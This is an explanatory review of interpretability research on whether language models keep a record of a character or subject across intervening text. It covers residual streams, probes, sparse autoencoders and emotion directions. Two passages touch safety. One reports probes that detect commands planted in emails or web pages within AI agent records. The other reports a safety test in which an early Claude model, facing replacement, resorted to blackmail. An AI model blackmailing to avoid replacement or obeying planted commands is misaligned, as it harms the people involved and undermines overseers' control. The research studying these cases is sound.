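# Do language models keep track of a subject through a text? Persistence of entity features in the residual stream

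## What it means for a model to keep track of a subject

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads text as *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. Most current language models are *transformers*, which compute a list of numbers (a *vector*) for each token and refine it through a stack of layers. But a text usually stays on its subject for much longer than one token, and researchers disagree about where the network represents that subject during passages about something else.

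A short passage makes the disagreement concrete:

> Mara, a patient woman, kept the lighthouse on the point. After dark the wind swung round to the west. Rain drove across the harbour and the waves broke over the sea wall. Two boats slipped their moorings. By midnight the thunder had moved inland. Then she lit the lamp again.

Current models easily resolve "she" to Mara, even though the four sentences between the name and the pronoun are about weather and boats and don't mention her. What do the network's vectors contain about Mara during those four sentences?

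### How information gets from one word to another

A text of a hundred tokens has a hundred *positions*. At each position a transformer keeps one vector, hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Whatever layer 10 adds is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between subtracts it.

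This preserves information from layer to layer at one position but does not carry it to the next token, where processing starts again from the bottom layer. At the bottom, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position; at the top, one fixed matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token. If there is a lasting record of Mara, it would most plausibly be in the *middle layers*, from about a third to three quarters of the way up.

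Only one component moves information between positions, and that is *attention*. (The other half of each layer, a feed-forward network, works on a single position at a time.) Attention consists of several *heads* running in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what one head adds to position *i* at layer *ℓ* as

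$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{\ell-1}\, W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j^{\ell-1}$ is the vector at position *j* after layer $\ell-1$, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies and in what form. The weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one. The head sets them by computing a *query* from position *i* and a *key* from every position up to and including *i*, then giving the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. At "she", a head whose query roughly means "a woman named earlier" could put most of its weight on "Mara" and copy from there.

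Since *j* never exceeds *i* in the formula, information flows only forwards. The vectors at "Mara" therefore don't change after the model has processed that word, whatever comes later in the story. A head at layer 20 reads the vectors that layer 19 produced at earlier positions, so it cannot use information that the model first computes there at layer 35.

A *recurrent* network, an older design than the transformer, reads a text in order and folds each token into a single running state. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* gives the update for modern versions as $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$. The state has a fixed size and is the network's only access to the past, so if it loses the information about Mara during the storm, the network cannot recover it from the earlier text. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*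 (2024) proves that a recurrent model that can look up any chosen item in a sequence of length *N* needs a state of at least *N/p* numbers, where *p* is the precision of each number in bits. The proof treats the state as a message. Someone who received only the state could recover any item, so the state must have room for all of them.

A transformer avoids this because it stores a key and a *value* (the material to copy) for every earlier token. Goomba Lab compares transformers to databases, which store each observation for later reference, and recurrent models to brains, which have a finite memory that is always on. The vectors of the storm sentences therefore don't need to contain any information about Mara, because the model can still read her own tokens.

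The residual stream at a later token can also carry information about Mara. Elhage and colleagues believed that the stream often sets aside some of its dimensions for tokens other than the present one. It might do so because the feed-forward networks read only the vector at their own position, so they can combine Mara with the storm only where one vector represents both. But Elhage and colleagues also expected space in the stream to be in very high demand, which is a reason not to keep Mara there. Only measurement can show whether a model does, because the design allows either.

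Some recent models combine attention and recurrence. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, according to *Tandem* (2026). In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran a context through this model and through Falcon-H1-3B-Instruct, kept either the stored keys and values or the recurrent state, discarded the other, and then asked a question. The models kept 64 to 98 percent of their usual accuracy at looking up an item with the keys and values alone, and none with the recurrent state alone. The pattern reversed for an instruction about which language to answer in, where the figures were about 1 percent with the keys and values alone and 70 to 80 percent with the recurrent state alone. Discarding half of a model's memory is unnatural and might exaggerate the split, but the split reappeared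 when the researchers paired the keys and values of one intact context with the recurrent state of another. So in a hybrid, attention seems to remain the route for looking up who kept the lighthouse, while the recurrent state can carry something like how the story is told.

### Reading the vectors and changing them

Researchers call the values in these vectors *activations*. A *feature* is a property of the text that activations encode and a person can name, such as the scene being at sea or the woman in it being patient.

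A *direction* is a vector of length one in the model's activation space that researchers take to stand for a feature. They often find it by averaging activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the mean across emotions.

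The *projection* of an activation *x* onto a direction *d* is their dot product, *d · x*, which measures how much of the direction the activation contains. Measuring the projection onto a Mara direction at each word of the storm passage is the most direct test of whether her representation persists, though it needs careful baselines.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to recover a fact from a model's activations. For example, they might train it to predict the keeper's character trait from the vector at "thunder". If the probe succeeds on passages it has not seen, the fact is *decodable* at that position, but this does not show whether the model *uses* it there.

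*Patching* tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the passage a second time with "a reckless woman" in the opening sentence, copy the activations at the storm sentences from that run into the original run, and ask the model what Mara was like. If the answer changes, the model used the activations at the storm sentences. If it changes only when they copy the activations at Mara's own tokens, the model used those instead.

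*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to see how the output changes. When Sofroniew and colleagues added their "hostile" direction at the words describing certain activities, the model's preference for those activities fell by an average of 303 points on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. The "blissful" direction raised it by 212.

### Three things "keeps track" can mean

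The claim that a model keeps track of Mara might mean that the model *carries* her. In that case, the vectors at "wind", "harbour" and "thunder" contain information about her that a good probe would find.

Or she might be missing from those vectors and still be *retrievable* from her own tokens. A transformer's design nearly guarantees this while the passage fits into the text the model can take in at once, so a correct answer to "who kept the lighthouse?" is no evidence that the model kept representing her during the storm. Sofroniew and colleagues came to a similar view of emotions. They trained a probe to detect a speaker's emotional state at every token, whether or not the state mattered at that moment. The probe did well on held-out dialogues of the same kinds but poorly on natural documents, where the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They concluded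 that if a constant record of a character's emotion exists at all, it is probably either nonlinear or implicit in the stored keys and values.

Finally, a model might represent Mara *again* when the text returns to her. Sofroniew and colleagues used passages in which two people feel different emotions and the text then refers back to each person. At a word such as "her", the direction for that person's emotion was weak in early layers and grew stronger in later ones, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. Almost everyone would expect a similar rise at "she" in the lighthouse passage, including people who think the model had carried Mara all along, so the disagreement is about the storm sentences.

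### Three views of the storm sentences

On the *persistent-record view*, activations at later positions continue to represent the subject. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that after a feature becomes active, later activations stay aligned with its direction, and that this alignment fades more slowly in natural documents than in text spliced together from unrelated sentences. If Mara's feature also fades slowly, the projection onto its direction should be lower at "thunder" than at her name, but clearly higher than in the same four sentences with no Mara before them.

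The *local view* is that a position represents mainly what is relevant to the current words and the next few. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, say that their emotion directions follow whatever emotion is relevant at each token and do not by themselves maintain any one character's state. On this view, Mara's projection should fall to its baseline once the text turns to the wind, and rise again at "she". Small bumps at the full stops would not refute the view, since each new sentence might begin with her name and the model has to allow for that when it predicts the next word.

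On the *slot view*, a position represents a small number of entities (people, objects or places that the text refers to), each in its own *slot*, a separate set of directions for the same traits. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters and probed layer 45 of 64. They found one slot for the character being described and another, largely orthogonal to it, for the previous character. If the storm counts as an entity, Mara's representation moves into the prior-entity slot as the storm begins, and a probe trained only on her own sentence would miss it there. It should then fade as the boats arrive, but it may not fade fully, because the first character in Bogdan and Lindsey's lists stayed decodable deep into the text, and Mara is the first in hers. It is unclear whether weather takes up a slot at all, since their entities were all people, with four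 sentences of description each.

### Topic, mention and attributes

The views are harder to compare because their supporters have measured different kinds of content, of which there are at least three. The *topic* is what the text is about, such as a lighthouse on a rough coast. The *mention* is the fact that somebody called Mara has appeared. *Bound attributes* are properties tied to a particular entity, so that patience and the job of keeper belong to Mara and not to whoever owns the boats. Binding requires more than the presence of "Mara" and "patient" in one vector. How models achieve it is a separate problem, though they may use internal markers that an entity and its attributes share.

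Topic seems the most likely to persist. The storm sentences renew it by mentioning a harbour and a sea wall, so a projection onto "the sea" would stay high at "waves" even if the model had discarded the opening sentence. Much of the broader evidence for persistence may have the same explanation. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 500 preceding tokens explain up to 80 percent of the variance of an activation, but subject matter, style and format could account for much of that without any contribution from features of a particular person.

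The mention is narrower, and the activation may not contain all of it even at the entity's own position. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tried to get a model to reproduce a whole name from the activation at the name's last token. They left the model unchanged and trained only an extra input vector, one for each layer they took activations from, to prompt it to produce the name. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, reproduced 64 percent of names from the activation alone and 93 percent when it could also see the surrounding text. Evidently, the activation lets the model find the name in the text more often than it contains the whole name.

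A model can retain an attribute but lose track of which subject it belongs to, so a probe that detects "patient" at "thunder" does not establish that the model still represents Mara as patient. Afendulev and colleagues showed their hybrid models a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", then asked whether "sunlight" had been in it. The models tended to accept such recombined words when they had only the recurrent state, but rejected them when they had only the keys and values. This result concerns recurrent states and word lists, so it provides little direct evidence about a transformer's residual stream, but it illustrates how a compressed memory can preserve the parts of a scene and lose which ones belonged together.

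### Text the model reads and text it writes

Most of these experiments use text that the model reads, but most of the practical interest is in text that it writes. A model writes by sampling a token, adding it to the input and predicting the next token from the longer text. The same tokens in the same order produce the same activations whether a person typed the storm sentences or the model generated them, so a finding about how activations represent Mara in given text is directly relevant to generated text.

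Writing differs from reading in which text the model processes, since the model's own sentences come from its predictions and a researcher's may not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when researchers put words into a model's answer that went against its preferences, the model's activations registered an internal "BUT". Activations just before an answer also contain information about what is coming. In eight short conversations, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion projections at the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, against 0.59 for projections at the end of the user's message. If a model writes the storm passage itself, its activations may contain information about Mara from the first sentence because the story is about to return to her at the lighthouse. A researcher who measured only finished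 text written by others might never see this.

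## The case that a record of the subject lasts from word to word

If the storm sentences still carry a record of the earlier text, their activations should resemble earlier activations more closely than their own words would explain. Researchers have measured this resemblance in several ways, and it lasts longer than expected if each position represented only its own word and the next. It is harder to establish whether the record is of the topic or of a character such as Mara.

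### How much of an activation the earlier text accounts for

The finding that the 500 preceding tokens explain up to 80 percent of an activation's variance comes from a geometric test. Lubana and colleagues took the activation $x_t$ at one position in many documents. For each document, they found the weighted sum of the preceding activations that comes closest to $x_t$. If $c_t$ is that closest point, the share explained is

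$$\frac{\sum_d \operatorname{var}(c_{t,d})}{\sum_d \operatorname{var}(x_{t,d})}$$

where *d* runs over the numbers in the vector and each variance is across documents.

Some of this share is due to chance. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google and one of the two tested, has vectors of 2,304 numbers, so 500 random directions would reproduce about 22 percent of an unrelated vector. Real activations also lie mostly along a limited set of directions, so activations from unrelated text could reproduce a larger share. Only the amount above such a baseline is evidence that a record of the subject persists.

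Activations also spread over more directions as a text goes on. Lubana and colleagues estimated the effective number of directions at position *t* as $1/\operatorname{tr}(C_t^2)$, where $C_t$ is the average of $x_t x_t^\top$ over documents, with each activation scaled to length one. If activations spread evenly over *k* perpendicular directions, this formula gives *k*. The number rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. We would expect this if later activations take in content from more and more of the preceding text, though the measure doesn't identify that content.

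To find out more about it, Lubana and colleagues developed *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which splits each activation into two parts:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}$$

The method assembles the *predictable* part $x_{p,t}$ from earlier activations, and the current token adds the *novel* part $x_{n,t}$. A small attention layer, separate from the language model's own, compares the current activation with all the earlier ones and blends the best matches into the predictable part. The method then describes the remainder as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Training minimizes the difference between the sum of the two parts and the real activation.

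A large predictable part means that much of the current activation can be built by blending activations from earlier in the text. This is weaker than being able to forecast it from those earlier activations, because the attention layer uses the current activation to select which ones to blend.

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, at layer 12 of 26, and obtained these figures:

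| | Predictable part | Novel part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reconstruction's size, web text | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| Variance explained, web text | 17% | 66% |
| Similarity to the slowly changing half of the signal | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Similarity to the quickly changing half | 0.18 | 0.75 |

For the last two rows, they treated the activations along a story as a signal over time and split it into slow and fast components with about equal energy. A similarity of 1 would mean that two sets of vectors have the same structure.

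The predictable part is large but explains little of the variance, so most of it must be something that barely changes from token to token. A record of the subject would produce this pattern, but so would a component that is the same in every text, and these figures don't distinguish between the two.

### What the predictable part follows

The experiments on particular kinds of text are more informative. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories in which events change abruptly, and label where each event begins. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens belonged to the same event, while the novel parts were mostly dissimilar either way.

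In chat transcripts, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and moved smoothly through each conversation. The researchers measured how much each path twisted, with lower numbers for straighter paths. The predictable part scored about 2, and the novel part scored 25 to 30. They had trained the method on the version of Gemma without chat tuning, so the method had not learned this pattern from chats.

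They also tried sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. They compared 50 of these with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the predictable parts of the subject, verb and object were nearly the same in both sets, while those between the novel parts varied widely. Lubana and colleagues argue that the predictable part keeps every reading the sentence allows so far. That may be right, but similarity between averaged phrases is indirect evidence.

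Only one of the experiments changed what the model did. The researchers placed nine common words on a three-by-three grid and generated a random walk of 500 tokens over it, so that the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the text itself. The predictable parts of the representations reproduced the shape of the grid when plotted in two dimensions. The researchers then replaced the representation at the last token with that of a different word. For four of the nine words, a modest share, the model's predictions shifted to the new word's neighbours. The same replacement with the novel part or with other methods had no such effect. Still, the current position contained structure that the model had built up over hundreds of tokens, and in those four cases the model used it.

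The story result gives only limited support to the persistent-record view, because the predictable part follows events. In the lighthouse passage the storm is a new event, so the predictable part should shift at "After dark the wind swung round". It could then stay steady through the storm without containing anything about the woman in the opening sentence.

Depth also matters, since the predictable part no longer dominated at layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that would interfere with choosing the next token. If so, a probe of those layers could miss a lasting record of the subject.

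### How long a single feature lasts

An activation can resemble earlier ones even if no single feature lasts long, because different features might account for the resemblance at different distances. Luo and colleagues therefore followed features one at a time.

They obtained the features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

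$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}} f_t + b$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, $f_t$ lists how active each feature is at position *t*, and *b* is a constant. The dictionaries had 16,384 features, of which about 20 were active at a typical token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each position separately, so any persistence in its features comes from the language model's activations, not the autoencoder.

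Let $p_j(t)$ be the projection of the activation at position *t* onto the direction of feature *j*. Luo and colleagues defined the feature's persistence after $\tau$ tokens as

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t+\tau) \mid j \text{ active at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t) \mid j \text{ active at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}$$

The denominator is how far the projection rises above its overall average when the feature becomes active, and the numerator is how much of that rise remains $\tau$ tokens later. A value of 1 means the whole rise remains, and 0 means the projection has returned to its average.

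The researchers computed this up to 512 tokens ahead in Gemma-2-2B (layer 12 of 26) and in Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model (layer 8 of 12). As a control, they spliced together sentences from different documents, so that each sentence was coherent but the text as a whole was not. Median persistence was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens in natural documents, but fell to about zero well before that in spliced text. They fitted the decline with a curve of the form $\tau^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ was about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for spliced text. Over the roughly 50 tokens between Mara's name and "she" in the lighthouse passage, the natural curve would fall to about 29 percent of its value at one token, and the spliced curve to about 3 percent.

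This is probably the best single result for the persistent-record view, since it is based on the model's own activations and has a sensible control. But the average in the numerator includes positions where the feature has become active again. An article about cosmology keeps using cosmology terms, each of which can reactivate the feature, and splicing removes those terms along with everything else that holds the article together. A model that kept no record would also show a slower decline in natural text than in spliced text, because people stay on topic.

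Luo and colleagues ran a second test that partly addresses this. They checked whether the features active some tokens earlier could correct errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction of the present activation, which would mean that the earlier features carry information the present ones miss. The correction was small. In Pythia, the features from one token earlier removed 0.6 to 0.9 percent of the error, and those from 32 tokens earlier removed 0.1 to 0.2 percent. In Gemma, the gain was about 0.4 percent at one token and 0.02 percent at 16. Features from unrelated documents gave no gain, so the effect is real, but it is tiny at the distances that matter for the storm.

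### Slow features and the subject of a text

Some features last much longer than others, and the longest-lasting ones might be those that record the subject. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves part of the dictionary for high-level features and adds a term to the training objective that rewards them for staying similar from one token to the next. These features are therefore steady partly because of the training. The method assumes that high-level features should stay similar between tokens, which is a substantial assumption because concept features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder often activate at scattered positions, according to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026).

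Luo and colleagues' *Persistent Sparse Autoencoder* learns how long each feature should last. It keeps a running state $h_j$ for every feature:

$$h_j(t) = \lambda_j\, h_j(t-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(t)$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the feature's activity at the current token, and the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states. Training raises the coefficient $\lambda_j$ towards 1 if retaining the feature's past activity improves the reconstruction, and otherwise lowers it towards 0, where the state follows the current token.

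Most features decayed quickly. The median coefficient was 0.125 in Pythia-160M, meaning that only an eighth of a typical state remains at the next token. The median was higher in larger models, reaching 0.338 in Pythia-12B. The slowest features correspond to broad subjects such as cosmology, cancer research, and ethnic conflict, whereas fast ones detect strings such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the word "function" in JavaScript. Even the slow features decay quickly relative to the length of a story. The largest coefficient among the published examples, 0.918 for a cosmology feature in Gemma, halves the state about every eight tokens and would leave between 1 and 2 percent after 50. To stay high for a whole article, the feature has to be reactivated repeatedly.

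To test what the slow features contain, the researchers joined passages on different academic subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at each token. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a token from the right subject above one from another subject, so guessing would score 0.5. In Gemma, a probe on the slowest 1 percent of features scored 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1 percent and 0.83 for the entire dictionary. Although the autoencoder was trained without subject labels, ranking its features by persistence alone picks out nearly all of the information about the subjects.

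However, the probe read the autoencoder's running states, a memory the language model doesn't have. Luo and colleagues checked how much difference this makes, using one text of four sentences on four subjects. Two tokens from the same subject were on average 0.57 more similar than two from different subjects when compared by the states of the slow features, but only 0.03 more similar when compared by the same features' activity at single tokens. Adding a running average with a fixed coefficient of 0.9 to an ordinary sparse autoencoder also raised the score of its full dictionary from 0.79 to 0.91. So clues about the subject are spread over many positions, and pooling them makes the subject much easier to read. This result could occur whether each position contains a weak copy of the subject or a few positions contain a strong one.

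There is some evidence that clues to the subject are spread unevenly through the text. Slow features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast features at nouns. In the lighthouse passage, the subject may therefore be easier to find at the full stops than at "harbour" or "thunder".

### A small set of slow directions

A sparse autoencoder finds directions that help reconstruct activations, but these may not be the directions that last. A researcher's preliminary study, posted to an online forum in June 2026, searched directly for lasting directions in layer 12 of 26 of Gemma-2-2B, using 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each.

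The study assigns a *timescale* to every direction *d*. It computes the projection $y_t = d \cdot x_t$ at every token of a document and subtracts the document's average, $\bar{y}$. The *autocorrelation* at lag *k* is the correlation between $y_t - \bar{y}$ and $y_{t+k} - \bar{y}$. It is high if a token with an above-average projection tends to have another one *k* tokens later. The study averages the autocorrelation over documents and defines the timescale as the smallest lag at which this average falls below a fixed threshold.

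The researcher compared 512 random directions, the 256 directions along which activations vary most, and 256 directions fitted on separate documents to be as predictable as possible from their own past values. The 90th-percentile timescale was 17 tokens for the fitted directions and 1 token for both other groups. Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced the fitted directions' timescale to 1 token, so the longer timescale depends on the order of the text and not just on which words it contains.

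The persistence is also concentrated, with about 31 directions accounting for some 80 percent of the total excess in timescale over a typical random direction. Random mixtures of these 31 were slow too, with a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for mixtures of the 31 highest-variance directions. The slow directions therefore seem to span a slow region of activation space. This would suit the persistent-record view very well, because a model that reserved a few dozen of its 2,304 dimensions for context would still have nearly all of them free for the current word.

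But the slow directions don't seem to be a separate store. When the researcher removed them from the activations, other slow directions fitted on different documents lost almost all their persistence, but removing the same number of high-variance directions had just as strong an effect. The slow directions also lie unusually close to what attention layers add to the residual stream. One would expect this if attention kept refreshing the record, but the researcher didn't intervene on attention to test that explanation. The study covers one model, one layer and one corpus, and the researcher published it early to collect objections.

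### What subtracting the average removes

As the timescale is defined, a perfectly steady record of Mara would have a timescale of 1 token, the same as a random direction. Suppose the projection onto her direction was 3 at every token of her story and 0 at every token of stories without her, with the same random variation added in both. The document average would be 3 in her story and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting it would leave only the random variation, which is uncorrelated from one token to the next.

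Some subtraction is needed because activations in all documents share a large common component, which would make nearly every direction look persistent. But subtracting each document's own average also removes whatever distinguishes that document from others throughout its length. This leaves signal that changes slowly within a document, as when a web page passes from a menu to an article to a legal notice, which may partly explain why formatting was so prominent among the slow directions.

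Der and colleagues studied the average itself, which gives an idea of what the subtraction discards. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the mean activation over each turn of a conversation, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Averaging smooths away details of single tokens and keeps what many positions share. The resulting features described the topic, tone and format of a turn and, in one case, the fact that an answer to a number puzzle was wrong. Another language model compared lists of features and judged the averaged features to be the more complete description of a turn in 88 percent of comparisons.

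Lubana and colleagues also subtracted the average in their comparison of story events, which would have removed the signal for a protagonist whom the model represented equally at every token. The persistence measure $R_j(\tau)$ avoids this problem because its baseline is the average over all the documents, so a feature that stayed high throughout one story would score close to 1. A short timescale in the forum study therefore doesn't contradict a high $R_j$ for the same direction, and it isn't evidence that the model has stopped representing the subject.

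### A lasting topic and a lasting entity

Most of what these studies found to last is topic. According to the forum study's cautious interpretation, its slow directions mostly track register, domain, formatting, site templates and leftovers from web scraping. Luo and colleagues' slow features represent fields of study and themes. None of this information requires the model to remember a particular person, and sentences like those about the storm supply most of it again on their own.

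Der and colleagues report a result that suggests the same thing. They gave a language model a description of one turn's features and asked it to pick out that turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 95 percent of the time with features from single tokens, but only 74 percent with those from the average. The features that last through a turn reveal more about the kind of text than about which particular text it is. This doesn't settle the matter for Mara, because a feature for one minor character might be too rare for any dictionary of this size to include.

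A direct test would hold the topic fixed and change only what the text says about Mara. Corpus-wide averages can't do this, so narrower experiments give better evidence about entities. These include Bogdan and Lindsey's experiment with lists, in which the first character stayed decodable, and probes for objects that a text has mentioned.

In the work on slow features, the study closest to this question is about hidden instructions. Luo and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B on records of an AI agent at work, some of which included a command planted in an email or web page. They used only attacks that had failed, so that no later harmful action would reveal the command. They trained probes at the end of the planted text and applied them up to 350 tokens later. The performance of probes on fast features and on ordinary sparse autoencoders fell towards chance, while the probe on the slow states kept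 a clearer signal. They then asked Gemma whether the record contained such a command. Adding a direction built from the slow features to the model's activation at the last token of the question shifted its answer more, and more consistently, than adding directions from the other features.

A planted command is a particular event rather than a topic, so this result is closer to the evidence required for the persistent-record view. But the slow states are again the autoencoder's running memory. The steering shows that Gemma's answer depends on that direction when it answers. It does not show whether Gemma kept the information in its activations for all 350 tokens or retrieved it from the planted text when the question came.

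## The case that activations hold mainly what matters at the current word

Emotions belong to particular people, so they are a better test than topics of whether a model keeps track of someone like Mara. A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. If a model represented characters' emotions this way, a character's sadness would remain readable in the model's activations while the text dealt with other things. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a lasting state in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not find one. Their study is the most direct evidence for the local view, though some of its results fit that view poorly.

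### A direction for each emotion

The directions come from the stories that the model wrote about 171 emotions. For each emotion it wrote 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through things like actions, dialogue and physical sensations. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{x}_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion *e*, its direction begins as

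$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{x}_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about someone with a problem. To remove other influences unrelated to emotion, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found their *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough of the top components, $u_1$ to $u_K$, to account for half the variance, and took out the part of $v_e$ that lay along them:

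$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_k \cdot v_e)\, u_k$$

Most of the experiments measure the projection onto $v_e'$ at a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

Averaging over a whole story should favour a lasting state, because it retains what most positions share and dilutes what appears at only a few. But even in the stories used to derive the directions, the projections were uneven, and they were generally highest in passages that expressed the emotion or let a reader infer it. If the model had represented a character as desperate throughout a story, one would expect the "desperate" direction to show it.

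The second subtraction, which takes high-variance directions out of the emotion vectors, might also have removed a slow part of them. In the forum study of Gemma-2-2B, removing the highest-variance directions also destroyed most of the persistence of the slow directions. However, Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold without this subtraction.

### Identical words after different openings

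A direction could also look local because it responds to vocabulary rather than to the subject itself. Stories about grief share many words even when none of them contains the word "grief", and activation along a direction that responded to those words would rise and fall with them, whatever else the model represented.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much vocabulary alone can explain. The method replaces a model's activations with *static word vectors*, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with, and averages them over a story. Anthropic did not release its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 that another model had written from the same prompt, covering 12 emotions. On topics held out from training, the averages separated each emotion from the other eleven with scores of 0.84 to 0.88, where chance is 0.5.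 Vocabulary could therefore account for much of what an emotion direction detects, although the comparison doesn't extend to experiments that change what a model does.

To rule out the effect of vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues compared activations at the same words after two different openings. A user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been either really hard or really good lately. Both prompts then mention a big anniversary party tomorrow, with close friends and live music, and ask for advice in identical words. Any difference between the activations at these shared words must come from the opening, through attention.

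In early layers, the projection onto "happy" differed at the words "hard" and "good" but barely differed afterward. In late layers, the difference continued into the shared text, where it peaked at "throwing" and persisted at a low level through the details of the party. It was large again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply.

This test is the study's closest match to the storm passage, and its result is mixed. Something does last through words that are the same in both versions, as the persistent-record view predicts. But the state of the marriage is relevant to the party, because throwing one means something different for a couple in trouble than for a happy couple. "Throwing" is also where the text first reveals that they are celebrating, so a peak there fits the local view. The low level during "closest friends and live music" could fit either view.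 It might be a weak record of the marriage, or the marriage might still have some slight bearing on those words. An ending about something unrelated, like the weather, would separate these explanations better. The test also used only one pair of prompts, measured along a single direction.

A second pair of prompts supports the local view more clearly. A user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The higher dose is life-threatening. In early layers the two versions looked alike at the digit that differed, but in later layers the "terrified" projection was higher for the dangerous dose, especially at the colon before the reply. Since the user is cheerful in both versions, the direction wasn't following the state of anyone the text describes, and the model needs to represent the danger to answer well.

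### Emotions that return with their owners

In 16 passages, two people feel different emotions and the text later refers back to each of them. These passages show that the model can connect an emotion to the person who feels it. A word like "her" has no emotional content, so when the projection onto the right emotion rises at that word, the model must have obtained the emotion from earlier in the text.

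The low projection onto the other person's emotion is just as informative. Both emotions had appeared in the same sentence, so a general residue of recent emotional words would have raised both projections at "her". Only the projection onto the emotion that matters for the upcoming text was high, which fits the local view well.

The rise from early to late layers is weaker evidence than it looks. Attention brings information about earlier text into each position over successive layers, so any representation of that information has to start low and increase. A model that carried both people's emotions at every word would therefore show a similar rise. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require measuring the later layers at the words between mentions, but the reported results are for the words that name the emotions and those that refer back to the people.

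Longer texts partly fill this gap. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model plays an assistant called Alex, who reads a company's emails and learns that an executive will soon replace it and is having an affair. The researchers tracked the "desperate" projection in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 through a run that ended in blackmail. The projection stayed at baseline during ordinary business emails and rose sharply when the executive begged a colleague to keep his secret. It was high again while the model, writing as Alex, reasoned that it had seven minutes left, and it fell when Alex returned to routine correspondence.

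One direction therefore represented the desperation of two characters in turn, and the projection onto it fell when neither character's desperation was relevant. In Anthropic's shorter account of the work, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the same pattern in fiction. While Claude writes a story, the directions follow the character's emotions, and they may go back to representing Claude's own when the story ends. A high projection doesn't show whose emotion is represented, so even one that stayed high for pages would not be a record of a particular person.

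### The present speaker and the other speaker

Conversations are a useful case because the listener's emotions often matter to the speaker. Sofroniew and colleagues took eight user messages that called for a reply in a different mood, and compared emotion projections at the end of each message with those at the colon before the reply. The correlation was only 0.11. The "loving" projection rose at the colon in all eight, whatever emotion the user had expressed. So within a few tokens, the model shifted from mainly representing the user's emotion to representing the one its reply would express.

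That leaves open whether the user's emotion was gone or only stored differently. To find out, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with each speaker's emotion chosen at random. They computed four directions for every emotion. Two represent the human's emotion, one at the human's words and one at the assistant's words. The other two do the same for the assistant's emotion.

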